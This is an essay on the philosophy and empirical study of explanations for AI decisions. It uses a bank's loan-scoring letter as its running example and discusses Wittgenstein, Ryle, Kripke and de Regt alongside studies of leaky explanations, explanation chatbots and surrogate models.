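Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published the dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* in 1895. In their introduction of the same title, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic.

The Tortoise takes two steps and a conclusion from Euclid's first proof, which constructs a triangle with equal sides:

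1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion is that these two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises, but not that the conclusion must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it to accept the conclusion by logic. Achilles asks it to grant one more statement:

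3. If 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion is true.

The Tortoise grants this as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. But there are now three premises, and the Tortoise can doubt that the conclusion follows from all three. Achilles therefore adds a fourth:

4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion is true.

The Tortoise grants that too, then points out that they need a fifth. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

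Achilles fails because he treats the move from premises to conclusion as another premise for the Tortoise to accept. Anyone prepared to use statement 3 could already have drawn the conclusion from 1 and 2, and adding statement 3 to the notebook doesn't help anyone else draw it.

The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose it tells A that applicants with fewer than 44 points fail and that she has 41. If she can't see that she has failed, it won't help to add, "If applicants with fewer than 44 points fail and you have 41, you have failed."

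The Tortoise understands every sentence but declines to draw the inference. Carroll's puzzle therefore shows that following an explanation takes something besides more statements. Carroll leaves the reader to work out what that is.

### Ryle's chess player

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) retells Carroll's story with a pupil who really is confused. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion but doesn't see that one follows from the other. His teacher gives him the missing "if" statement, and he recites it but still doesn't see. Ryle thinks this is the wrong kind of help, because knowing a rule of inference means knowing how to get from some facts to others. A person shows this knowledge by reasoning well, even if she has never heard of logic.

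Ryle uses the same argument against the much more general view that people act intelligently only by first considering a suitable rule. People can also consider a rule well or badly. To do it well, they would first have to consider another rule, and another before that, so they could never begin. Ryle compares this to lending, where nobody could borrow money if nobody had any. Likewise, if people could get understanding only from explanations they already understood, they would never understand anything.

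He also imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he knows. The weak player can learn them by heart and still play stupidly, because he doesn't notice which maxim fits the position or doesn't see how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would raise the same difficulty. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) makes the same point with instruction manuals. To follow one, you need to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that required a second manual, the second would require a third, so people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

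Ryle calls rules "banisters for toddlers", meaning that they help people who are still learning. A might need a note on how to read feature importance the first time she sees it, but ignore the note a year later.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) argued that to know how to do something is to know a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do it. They added that people can act on this knowledge without considering it first. Other critics describe the dispute as one about mental states of grasping propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies that this description begs the question against Ryle. The bank doesn't need to take sides, because the regress stops on either view. Neither requires a person to consult an explanation before using what she knows.

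### Wittgenstein's signpost

Ludwig Wittgenstein deals with meaning more directly in *Philosophische Untersuchungen* (*Philosophical Investigations*), published posthumously in 1953. In section 87 he imagines explaining that by "Moses" he means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt. Someone could then ask what he means by "Israelites" and "Egypt", and could keep asking, even about words like "red" and "sweet". An imaginary objector protests that the explanation is then never complete, so he will never understand it.

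Wittgenstein replies that one explanation can rest on another but doesn't need another "unless we require it to avoid a misunderstanding". He means a misunderstanding that would actually arise, not every one that someone could imagine. Imagining a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door each time he goes out doesn't make you doubt your own door.

On this view, understanding doesn't always require an explanation, which gives the bank a way to decide what to explain. "Loan" could easily mislead A if she has a credit card and doesn't know whether the bank counts it as a loan, so the bank should tell her. She could in theory wonder whether "you" refers to her, but the bank needn't explain that.

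A signpost could also puzzle a traveller, who might not know whether to go the way its finger points or the opposite way. Wittgenstein observes that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and that this is an empirical matter. Likewise, the bank can find out which words in its letters confuse applicants only by studying applicants.

#### Why another interpretation may not help

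A few pages before section 198, Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to count in twos and is asked to continue past 1000. The pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he takes the order "add two" to mean what we would mean by "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can try to correct him with a longer instruction, but the pupil could misread that too.

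Whatever the pupil writes will fit the rule on some interpretation, so a rule seems unable to determine what anyone should do. Wittgenstein answers in section 198 that an interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets" and so can't support the rule. He concludes in section 201 that if every action can agree with the rule on some interpretation, it can also conflict with the rule on another, and then there is no such thing as following or breaking the rule.

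Since people do follow rules, Wittgenstein concludes that they can grasp a rule in a way "which is not an interpretation", and that they show this grasp in what they do from case to case. He would use the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher use the word in a similar sense, for turning one explanation into another. In both senses, a person must still be able to use the result of the interpretation.

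People acquire this ability by being trained to react to signposts in a certain way, in a community that regularly uses them. If someone asks Wittgenstein to justify how he follows a rule, he will eventually run out of reasons. In section 217, he compares this to hitting bedrock with a spade, when all he can say is, "This is simply what I do." He says this only after giving every reason he has, and any new one would be less certain than the practice it was meant to support.

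In the same section, Wittgenstein warns that people sometimes want an explanation for the sake of its form. He compares such an explanation to a sham corbel, a bracket on a wall that looks as if it supports something but doesn't. If a bank adds a second chart to explain the first because its policy requires a chart, the second chart may not explain anything.

### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke (1982) thought these passages contained a much more alarming argument. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should now answer 5 to be consistent with what she meant before.

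The suggestion is absurd, but it is hard to say which fact about her refutes it. Her past answers fit both operations. If she says that she learned to add by counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. How she is disposed to answer may not settle the question either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and Kripke argued that a disposition shows what she will answer, not what she ought to answer.

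The bank could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a clerk has seen only applicants with two or four loans, and has correctly taken one point off each. He might believe that the bank subtracts the square of the distance from three, or that it subtracts the distance itself. The two rules give the same result in every case he has seen, but A would lose four points under the first and two under the second. The bank can clear this up by showing him the formula. Kripke's sceptic would then ask what makes it true that the clerk means squaring when he reads the exponent 2.

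On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person, considered alone, makes it true that she means addition. If her answers agree with other people's often enough, they say she means addition.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, and separately John McDowell, objected in 1984 that Kripke had mistaken the paradox in section 201 for Wittgenstein's own view. In the next paragraph Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because it assumes that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. The objection is convincing as a point about the book, but less satisfying as an answer to the sceptic, who still wants to know what about the woman makes her mean addition.

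But the sceptic gives the bank no reason to write another note, since he could reinterpret that one too.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) proposes that scientists understand a phenomenon when they are able to use a theory to predict how it will behave. For this, the theory has to be intelligible to them, which roughly means that it has qualities they value because these make it easier to use.

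De Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, as described in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, offers a test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without working out by how much, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

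De Regt wrote this for physicists, but it works quite well for the bank's formula. Without working out anyone's score, someone who is comfortable with squares can see that each loan above three counts against A more than the last, so A would gain more by going from five loans to four than from four to three.

This test differs from computer scientist Zachary Lipton's criterion of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to do the whole calculation. A linear model with ten thousand inputs fails Lipton's test, but anyone can see that raising an input with a positive weight will raise the result. A patient person could work through a short but tangled formula and still have no idea what to expect until she reached the end. The printout of the bank's neural network fails both tests.

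#### Who can see it

De Regt intends the test to give different results for different people, which is why he mentions the context. A developer may look at (L − 3)² and picture the curve, while A may need the table of her scores for one to six loans. So whether the bank's formula needs an interpretation depends on who has to understand it.

A harder case is the reader who is confident but wrong. Suppose A reads "−3 for loans" and immediately concludes, without calculating, that with no loans she would have got her three points back and passed with 44. In fact she would have scored 36. Strictly speaking, she hasn't met de Regt's condition, because nobody can recognise a consequence that doesn't exist. The test therefore stands, but A can't use it to detect her mistake, which feels to her just like understanding.

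According to *Understanding Physics* (2021), J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that scientists, too, have felt throughout history that they understood something when their explanation was wrong. Wittgenstein notes that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it. So somebody who knows what the model does has to compare A's predictions with the model's results.

She might also predict correctly from an explanation that is false. The review objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence, and still give no understanding. De Regt allows scientists to use idealised and even fictional models, which is reasonable for a physicist who pictures molecules as tiny balls, but less reasonable for A. If the bank told her a simple story that happened to predict her score for any number of loans, she could use it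 to plan her next application, but not to contest the reasons for her refusal. De Regt's test can therefore show whether she can read the explanation, but the bank needs separate evidence that the explanation is true of its model.

### What a heat map leaves out

Doctors face this problem in practice with heat maps, which colour the parts of a medical image that counted most towards a model's result. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* says they show the areas that the AI "has concentrated on". Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, see an *interpretability gap* here. The map shows which areas mattered, but the viewer has to work out what in those areas affected the result.

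Imagine a model detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray and the map highlights a patch of the left lung. The patch may contain a cloudy area, which a radiologist would count as a sign of pneumonia, but also the edge of the heart and a faint texture produced by the X-ray machine. If the radiologist would have looked at the cloudiness, she will naturally assume the model did too, and nothing in the map indicates otherwise.

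This is a real misunderstanding of the sort that, according to section 87, we should prevent, but it doesn't start an infinite regress. The radiologist can read the map. She knows that bright areas mattered more, and a longer legend wouldn't help her. She needs a further fact about the model. Researchers could look for it by editing the image, for instance by removing the cloudiness while keeping the texture, and checking whether the model still detects pneumonia.

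The gap also matters more in some images than in others. Some image classifiers have learned to recognise wolves by the snow around them, because every wolf in their training photos stood in snow. If a heat map for such a classifier highlights the snow and not the animal, a viewer can't tell whether the snow's whiteness or its texture was responsible, but she knows enough to distrust the classifier.

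Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, meaning tests of the model on data from inside and outside the hospital that built it, and warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable. The interpretability gap supports only part of this position: it is a good reason not to trust a diagnosis just because the map looks sensible. But validation measures how often the model is right over many patients, and the radiologist still has to decide about the one in front of her. If she can have only one, a known error rate is safer than a map she is likely to misread. She would be better off with both the error rate and the results of the editing experiment.

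### Is a full explanation impossible?

Some philosophers draw a much larger conclusion about AI from Wittgenstein. Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that it is futile to hope for a complete explanation of deep neural networks, and that people will have to make do with partial interpretations.

The argument begins with W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist in a country whose language nobody has translated. A local points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", which might mean the rabbit, its ears, or an animal in that position. Demichelis thinks an image classifier is in the same situation when people show it labelled photos, so it is no surprise if it attaches the word "wolf" to snow. The second part, which comes from Wittgenstein, is that if people apply words without a further rule for applying them, and a network learns from examples much as people do, then there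 may be no rule behind its use of "cat" and "dog" to discover.

The comparison with Quine's linguist is weaker than it looks. Quine's most troublesome alternatives were like "undetached rabbit part", which is present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing can never separate the two. But we can easily separate wolves from snow by showing the classifier a wolf on grass and a snowy field without a wolf.

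It also doesn't follow from Wittgenstein that a network has no rule. Its parameters determine what it will do with any image, whether or not anyone can restate this in terms of features like ears and whiskers. Demichelis grants that someone could see all the calculations and still not understand them. That is a serious problem about what people can follow, but the regress adds nothing to it.

Much also depends on how "explainability" is defined. Demichelis reserves the word for explanations with no ambiguity at all, the kind mathematics is supposed to provide. Even a train timetable would fail that standard. Wittgenstein saw little use for such a standard. He points out that "Stay roughly here" may work perfectly well, and that "inexact" doesn't mean "unusable". Correia, in *Analysis and explanation in the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that Wittgenstein accepted analysing what people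 say to clear up a misunderstanding, but rejected the idea that analysis could continue until everything was completely exact. Demichelis treats the lack of a final explanation as a loss, but in section 87 of the *Investigations* Wittgenstein suggests that we don't need one.

Demichelis also holds, oddly, that only a person's subjective sense of understanding can be evidence that she has understood. Ryle would have disagreed. He describes someone who has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far a village is from Henley, can't use it to work out how far the village is from Oxford. Ryle says this person has the knowledge in a museum and not in a workshop, however sure of it he feels.

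Demichelis thinks a liberal society must still insist on attempts to interpret systems that may discriminate, and doesn't use the argument to excuse companies. That is right, but defending it doesn't require accepting that full explanation is impossible.

*Practice Makes Human* (2025), a chapter in a book on Wittgenstein and AI, also holds that people can't understand black-box systems. Changing one parameter during training can affect millions of others, and the chapter concludes that the function a trained system ends up with is essentially unknowable to humans. It contrasts this with a very large decision tree, whose individual steps are easy to inspect even though nobody can take in the whole tree at a glance.

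"Unknowable" is too strong, since the company can print out the function, and each step in a neural network is only a little arithmetic. The contrast with the tree is still good because a step such as "Does she have more than four loans?" uses words that people already know how to use, a point in the spirit of Wittgenstein. Nobody has a use for the information that the value at neuron 456 is 0.42, an example from Demichelis.

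People can develop new practices for reading what they couldn't read before. An X-ray looks like a grey blur to most people, but radiologists learn to read X-rays by looking at many of them with someone who can correct their mistakes. Researchers might learn to read parts of a network in a similar way, by finding patterns they can use to predict what the network does, and no regress argument can rule this out in advance.

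### When to add an interpretation

The bank can't wait for A to ask what its letter means, because she has no reason to ask if she is sure that having no loans would have changed the decision. The bank has to find out how applicants read the letter and correct any misreadings that would affect what they do next.

Sometimes it is better to replace a figure than to add a note explaining it. Here, it would be simpler for the bank to replace the −3 with a few results: she would have scored 44 with four loans, 45 with three, and 36 with none. A note saying that the −3 compares her with the average past applicant would be accurate, but she would have to work out what that implies for her, and she might still believe that fewer loans are always better.

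Wittgenstein recommends teaching someone a new concept through examples and practice, and insists that a teacher who does this is not holding anything back. But A can still continue the examples wrongly. From the scores for no loans and three loans, she might guess that one loan would give her 39 points, when it would give her 41. She would fail with either score, so the bank doesn't need to correct that mistake.

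## Saying what an explanation does not show

A reader can know exactly what an explanation means and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. Suppose the bank tells A that the −3 for her loans compares her with the average past applicant. She understands this and shows the letter to her friend C, who has only one loan. C has also made 90 per cent of his payments on time, so his score is 40 + 5 − 4 = 41. The bank turned him down too, and his letter contains the same numbers as hers.

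| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 5 | 1 |
| Score | 41 | 41 |
| Feature importance | +5 for payments, −3 for loans | +5 for payments, −3 for loans |
| Score with one more loan | 36 | 44 |
| Score with one fewer loan | 44 | 36 |

One more loan would lower A's score by five points but raise C's by three. If they both take the −3 as a reason to pay off a loan, A will pass next time and C's score will drop to 36. Neither can tell from the −3 whether more loans or fewer would help, because it is the same for both of them although the right answer is different.

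An explanation doesn't answer a question if two people could get the same explanation even though the answer to the question is different for each of them. An explanation's *scope* is the set of conclusions it supports. The scope of the −3 includes how much A's loans counted against her, compared with the average past applicant, but not what would happen if she had more or fewer loans.

ICE curves and counterfactuals have limits too. A's curve for payments is a straight line that rises half a point for each percentage point of payments made on time. If past applicants had made 90 per cent of their payments on time on average, instead of 80, the curve would look the same, but her payments would have contributed 0 to her score instead of +5. So she can't tell from the curve how much her payments contributed.

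A reader given only the counterfactual that she would have passed with four loans might think that her loans counted more than her payments, when they counted less. The other counterfactual, that she would have passed with a 96 per cent payment record, might lead the reader to think that her payments had counted against her.

### How readers fill the gaps

Xuan and colleagues studied how people come to draw such conclusions. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. Each saw the feature importances, a counterfactual and the ICE curves for an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31. The interviewees looked at one explanation at a time, answered four questions from it and described their reasoning. None of the explanations could answer all four questions. The numbers in the table show how many of the nine people inferred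 an answer that the explanation didn't support:

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact? | Within scope | 7 | 9 |
| Did this input help or hurt the score? | Within scope | 4 | 6 |
| Would raising this input raise the score? | 4 | 1 | Within scope |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Within scope | Within scope |

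People generally answered well when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and made up a rule to get an answer from it. One interviewee argued that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". With this rule, C would take out a second loan and pass, but A would take out a sixth and end up with 36 points. Another interviewee assumed that the steepest ICE curve belonged to the most important input. The questions may have encouraged people to guess, since each implies that there is an answer to find.

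Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term borrowed from software development. Programmers use tools that hide the details of how a computer works, and a tool is leaky if they sometimes need to know those details to use it properly. An explanation is leaky if a person can read it correctly only by knowing something it hides, such as how a method calculated its numbers. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question a person wants it to answer. Feature importance isn't leaky for someone who only wants to know which input counted most, but it is for someone who wants to know what to change. Nearly any explanation will be leaky for some question, so calling one leaky isn't very informative unless you name the question.

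The interviewees also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants. That would be true of the bank's formula, because it is additive. But Alex's score came from a neural network, where the curves can differ in shape from one applicant to another, and a single person's curve doesn't show which kind of model produced it.

All nine also added up the effects of changing several inputs at once. The paper counts this as a correct use of ICE curves, which is too generous. A can safely add the three points she would gain from one fewer loan to the one point she would gain from paying on time two percentage points more often, but in a neural network, two changes together may have a much larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

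The bank can't solve the problem just by making its letters easier to read. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), by members of the same group, tested 200 lay people on four kinds of explanation and asked them about information each one contained and information it left out. People were especially likely to read too much into the explanations they found easiest to understand, and they were overconfident when they did.

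### Why a second explanation may not help

One way to deal with the gaps in an explanation is to pair it with another, so that each covers what the other leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* as an alternative to warnings, such as a note telling a doctor that an explanation applies only to one patient. They argue that an explanation leaves out too much to list, and that a long list would overwhelm readers.

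They suggest choosing a second explanation that clarifies what readers are most likely to get wrong about the first. It should mostly add new information, but share enough with the first for people to connect the two. It can also take a broader or closer view. For example, if the first explanation shows how an input affects the price of one house, the second could show how that input affects house prices in general.

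One of their examples is a model that predicts heart attacks. A patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to her result may think she only has to lower her cholesterol. A counterfactual could show her that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. But if she saw only the counterfactual, and not how much cholesterol contributed, she might conclude that cholesterol mattered less than blood pressure and exercise.

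The 2025 paper also defines measures of how much two explanations overlap. These measures depend on how much intelligible information each explanation contains, but the paper suggests only rough indicators of that, such as length and the number of new concepts. So a designer would have to judge pairs of explanations by eye or test them on people.

Pairing would, in principle, help A and C. Their letters would no longer be the same, because the nearest counterfactual is four loans for A and two for C. But the interviews suggest that people may not use the second explanation as intended. After the nine interviewees had seen the three explanations separately, Xuan and colleagues showed them all three on one dashboard and asked the same questions again. The dashboard contained every answer, but people tended to settle on the chart they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One person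 had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, then saw that the feature importances seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the feature importances and ignored them.

The interviewees then asked a chatbot questions, and it answered each one with a suitable explanation. It never told them that they couldn't get the answer from the explanation they had started with, and they often kept their misreadings. One person read about feature importance and still thought that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another wanted to keep using ICE curves to rank the inputs because the curves showed the effects of changes as well as the current position.

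These people had received the right information without learning that they had misread the first chart. Xuan and colleagues compare this to research on misconceptions in education, where presenting only the correct fact often leaves a false belief in place. Texts work better if they state the false belief, explain why it is wrong and give the right answer.

### Disclosing the limit and answering the question

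Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator on this principle. When someone asks a question, the chatbot checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If not, it says why and then shows one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asked which input matters most, the chatbot would tell them that the curve shows only how the score changes with one input, not how much that input contributed to the current score. It would then show the feature importances.

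The researchers tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half of them saw feature importances and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also question a version of the chatbot that disclosed limits but didn't offer another explanation, and a third group had the full version. After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, without the chatbot. The explanation could answer only four of these questions, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People recognised the following shares of the unanswerable questions:

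| | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits disclosed | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits disclosed and a second explanation added | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The figures in the first row are remarkably low. Judging by the answer options, someone who ticked boxes at random would have recognised about 28 per cent of the unanswerable questions about feature importance and more than 20 per cent of those about ICE curves. The low figures also make it unlikely that the interviewees went wrong only because nobody had offered them "cannot tell" as an answer.

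People learned from the chatbot to distinguish the questions that an explanation could answer from those it couldn't, rather than merely to tick "cannot tell". That answer was wrong for the four answerable questions, so people who overused it would have done worse on them. Instead, with feature importance, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6 per cent to 79.2 per cent when the chatbot disclosed limits, and to 80.4 per cent when it also offered a second explanation. With ICE curves, this full version raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points.

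Coaching may explain part of the improvement from adding a chatbot to the explanation. The chatbot's instructions told people that their goal was to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide", and suggested questions very similar to those in the test. People without the chatbot didn't see these instructions, and they finished about six minutes sooner on average. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. In that comparison, adding a second explanation improved recognition by 16 percentage points for feature importance and 26 for ICE curves.

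No group received a second explanation without a disclosure, so the experiment can't show that the disclosure is necessary. The only evidence for that comes from the nine interviews. The experiment also used only lay readers, two kinds of explanation and one credit scenario, and it didn't test whether people remembered the lesson later. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

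People who were told the limits of a feature importance explanation rated it as less detailed than people who saw the explanation alone. Adding a second explanation removed this effect. The explanation did lack details that people wanted, and those who rated it higher probably hadn't noticed, so the lower rating is a poor reason for a bank to keep quiet about limits.

The chatbot, which used a language model to match each question to an explanation, also made mistakes. It chose a suitable explanation for 83 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. A customer who asks what to change and gets the wrong chart may be worse off than one who gets no chart, so the bank would need a more reliable system or a clerk who knows the charts well.

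### Data scientists read too much into charts as well

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had charts from SHAP, and others had charts from a generalised additive model, the same type as the bank's formula. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so that the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age.

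Only four of the 11 raised any doubt about the jump. One person didn't know why being 38 should matter so much, but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who all had access to a tutorial, and asked what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a prediction about one person. Only 5.6 per cent described it accurately, and another 16.4 per cent got it partly right. More than half didn't understand it, and they often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. The rest roughly repeated the axis label, so some of them may have known more than they wrote.

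The researchers rearranged the names on the charts shown to about half of the people in the survey, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. More encouragingly, people with the additive model read its charts more accurately than people with SHAP read theirs, and those with more experience of machine learning were more accurate and more reluctant to use the model.

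The data scientists often made a different mistake from the interview subjects, who wanted advice about changing a score. A chart can show that a model gives a lot of weight to being 38 without showing that it should. A developer who treats the chart as evidence that the model is sensible is inferring more than it shows, even if they have read every number correctly.

Kaur et al. (2024) note that several studies have found similar misuse and excessive trust among both lay people and practitioners. More expertise may not solve this. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP charts to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists exploring data on Titanic passengers. The novices let the charts guide them, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. On ten questions about the model, the novices scored 80.9 per cent and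 the experts 74.2 per cent, apparently because the novices had studied the charts more thoroughly. The difference is small for a study of 23 people, but it suggests that experts can miss things by skimming, even if they are less likely to trust a chart too much.

### Does it help to talk it over?

A conversation would let A ask about whatever the letter left out, and chatbots have made such conversations cheap to offer. Experiments so far suggest that the benefit depends on who or what answers.

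He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's prediction and could change their minds. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, and others could get the same kinds through a conversation. The conversation improved understanding of the system only a little. People in both groups relied on the system too much, and a conversation powered by a large language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do.

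In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), people predicted how many bikes a rental service would hire out in an hour, with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made mistakes such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. Some could also question a chatbot, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

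Participants' predictions were off by 99 bikes on average and the model's by 121, so people corrected some of its errors. However, the chatbot group did no better than the other group at predicting demand, understanding the model or identifying where it went wrong, and people didn't use either kind of help much. This trial run for a larger study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group without help, so we can't tell whether the list or the chatbot was useful. Participants may have beaten the model partly because they know that few people want to cycle in very strong wind.

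Human experts have done better. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) showed people explanations of three neural networks that made identical predictions for different reasons. People had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new data, which they could do only by understanding the explanations. An open-ended conversation with an expert posing as an automated system improved their understanding and made them trust and accept the explanations more.

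An expert can notice that a question rests on a misreading and correct it before answering. The plain chatbot in the interviews about Alex didn't do this, and the Explanation Navigator was an attempt to build one that would. So if the bank wants to offer A a conversation, it should judge the chatbot by whether it corrects misreadings, not by how fluently it answers.

### When to disclose a limit

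Xuan and colleagues recommend waiting for a question and then disclosing only the limitation relevant to it. This works well in a conversation, where the question often shows what the person has misunderstood. If A looks at her ICE curves and asks which input matters most, she probably believes the curves can show her.

Waiting for questions works less well in a letter. If A is sure that the −3 means she should get rid of her loans, she has no reason to ask. The bank should therefore state a limit of the explanation at once if readers are likely to overlook it and could harm themselves by acting on their mistake. It can leave other limits until someone asks, in keeping with Wittgenstein's section 87.

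The bank can use people's questions to learn what they misunderstand. In the online experiment, 77.5 per cent of the questions people asked the two chatbots were outside the scope of the explanation they were shown. The most common of these were about what to change when the explanation was feature importance, and about which inputs mattered most when it was ICE curves. The instructions encouraged people to look for limits, so the bank's customers might ask such questions less often, but they are likely to want to know the same things.

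For A and C, the most dangerous limit of the explanation is that it does not show what to change, so the letter should say so. The bank could write, "The −3 does not mean that you should have as few loans as possible. With your payment record, you would pass with two, three or four." The bank would then be disclosing the limit and also giving the applicant the numbers of loans that would pass, which can't be worked out from the −3. Both sentences would be true in either letter, and they would lead A, but not C, to pay off a loan.

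The letter needn't mention that the −3 applies only to A, because A has no decision to make about anyone else. Developers and auditors do make such decisions, so the bank should state that limit at the top of any chart it gives them. It should also warn its developers that a chart of what the model does is not evidence that the model is right.

None of these experiments compared stating an explanation's limits in advance with stating them in reply to a question. An early warning could prevent a misreading, which might be easier than correcting one later, but people may skip a warning about a mistake they haven't yet made. The bank could test this by including the warning in some applicants' letters and giving it to others only when they ask, then checking what applicants in each group think they should do about their loans.

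## Checking an explanation produced by another model

A letter can be clear and honest about its limits and still describe the model incorrectly. While the bank uses its formula, anyone can check the −3 by hand. If the bank switches to a large neural network, its explanations will have to come from a simpler model that copies the network, a program that describes what happens inside it or, if the network is a language model, the network's own account of what it did. Any of these can be wrong about the network.

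### Rudin's case against the second model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that banks, hospitals and courts should avoid this position altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she uses "explanation" in a common technical sense, to mean a separate model that reproduces most of what a black box does. If the copy reproduced everything, the bank could use it instead of the black box. An imperfect copy that agrees with the network about 90 per cent of applicants is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and A can't tell which group she is in.

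A copy can also match the original's predictions while using different information. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a copy could make nearly the same predictions from race. Its explanation, that the model expects someone to be arrested because he is black, would then be false. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

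The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose its network takes points off people with five loans, and that in the bank's data everyone with five loans rents their home and nobody else does. A copy could take the same points off renters instead and match the network on every past applicant. The bank would then tell A that renting had counted against her, and she could buy a flat, keep her five loans and be rejected again.

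Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. She reports that a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. In her experience, complex models have little advantage when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as a bank's usually are. If a short formula predicts defaults as well as the network does, the bank has no good reason to switch to the network.

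Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is less convincing, because it applies only to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. The statement "With four loans you would have passed" can be exactly true of a network that nobody can understand, although the bank couldn't use it to score other applicants.

### When a rough copy is good enough

De Regt accepts that scientists can use idealised models, and a rough copy of a network may be useful in the same way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has never demanded strict truth, and tries to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplified explanation can give real insight to people who know where it differs from the model.

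Checking whether a simpler copy of a neural network explains it requires measuring the copy's errors. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) includes this measurement in its definition of an explanation. One first chooses a set of inputs and measures how badly each candidate copy approximates the network on them. Among the copies with close to the smallest error, the simple ones count as explanations. A copy might therefore explain how the network treats people with three to six loans but not how it treats anyone else.

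The bank would have to choose the set carefully. Suppose its copy is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and all ten errors are among the 20 who scored within three points of the pass mark. The copy is then right about only half of the applicants with most reason to contest the decision, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 90 per cent.

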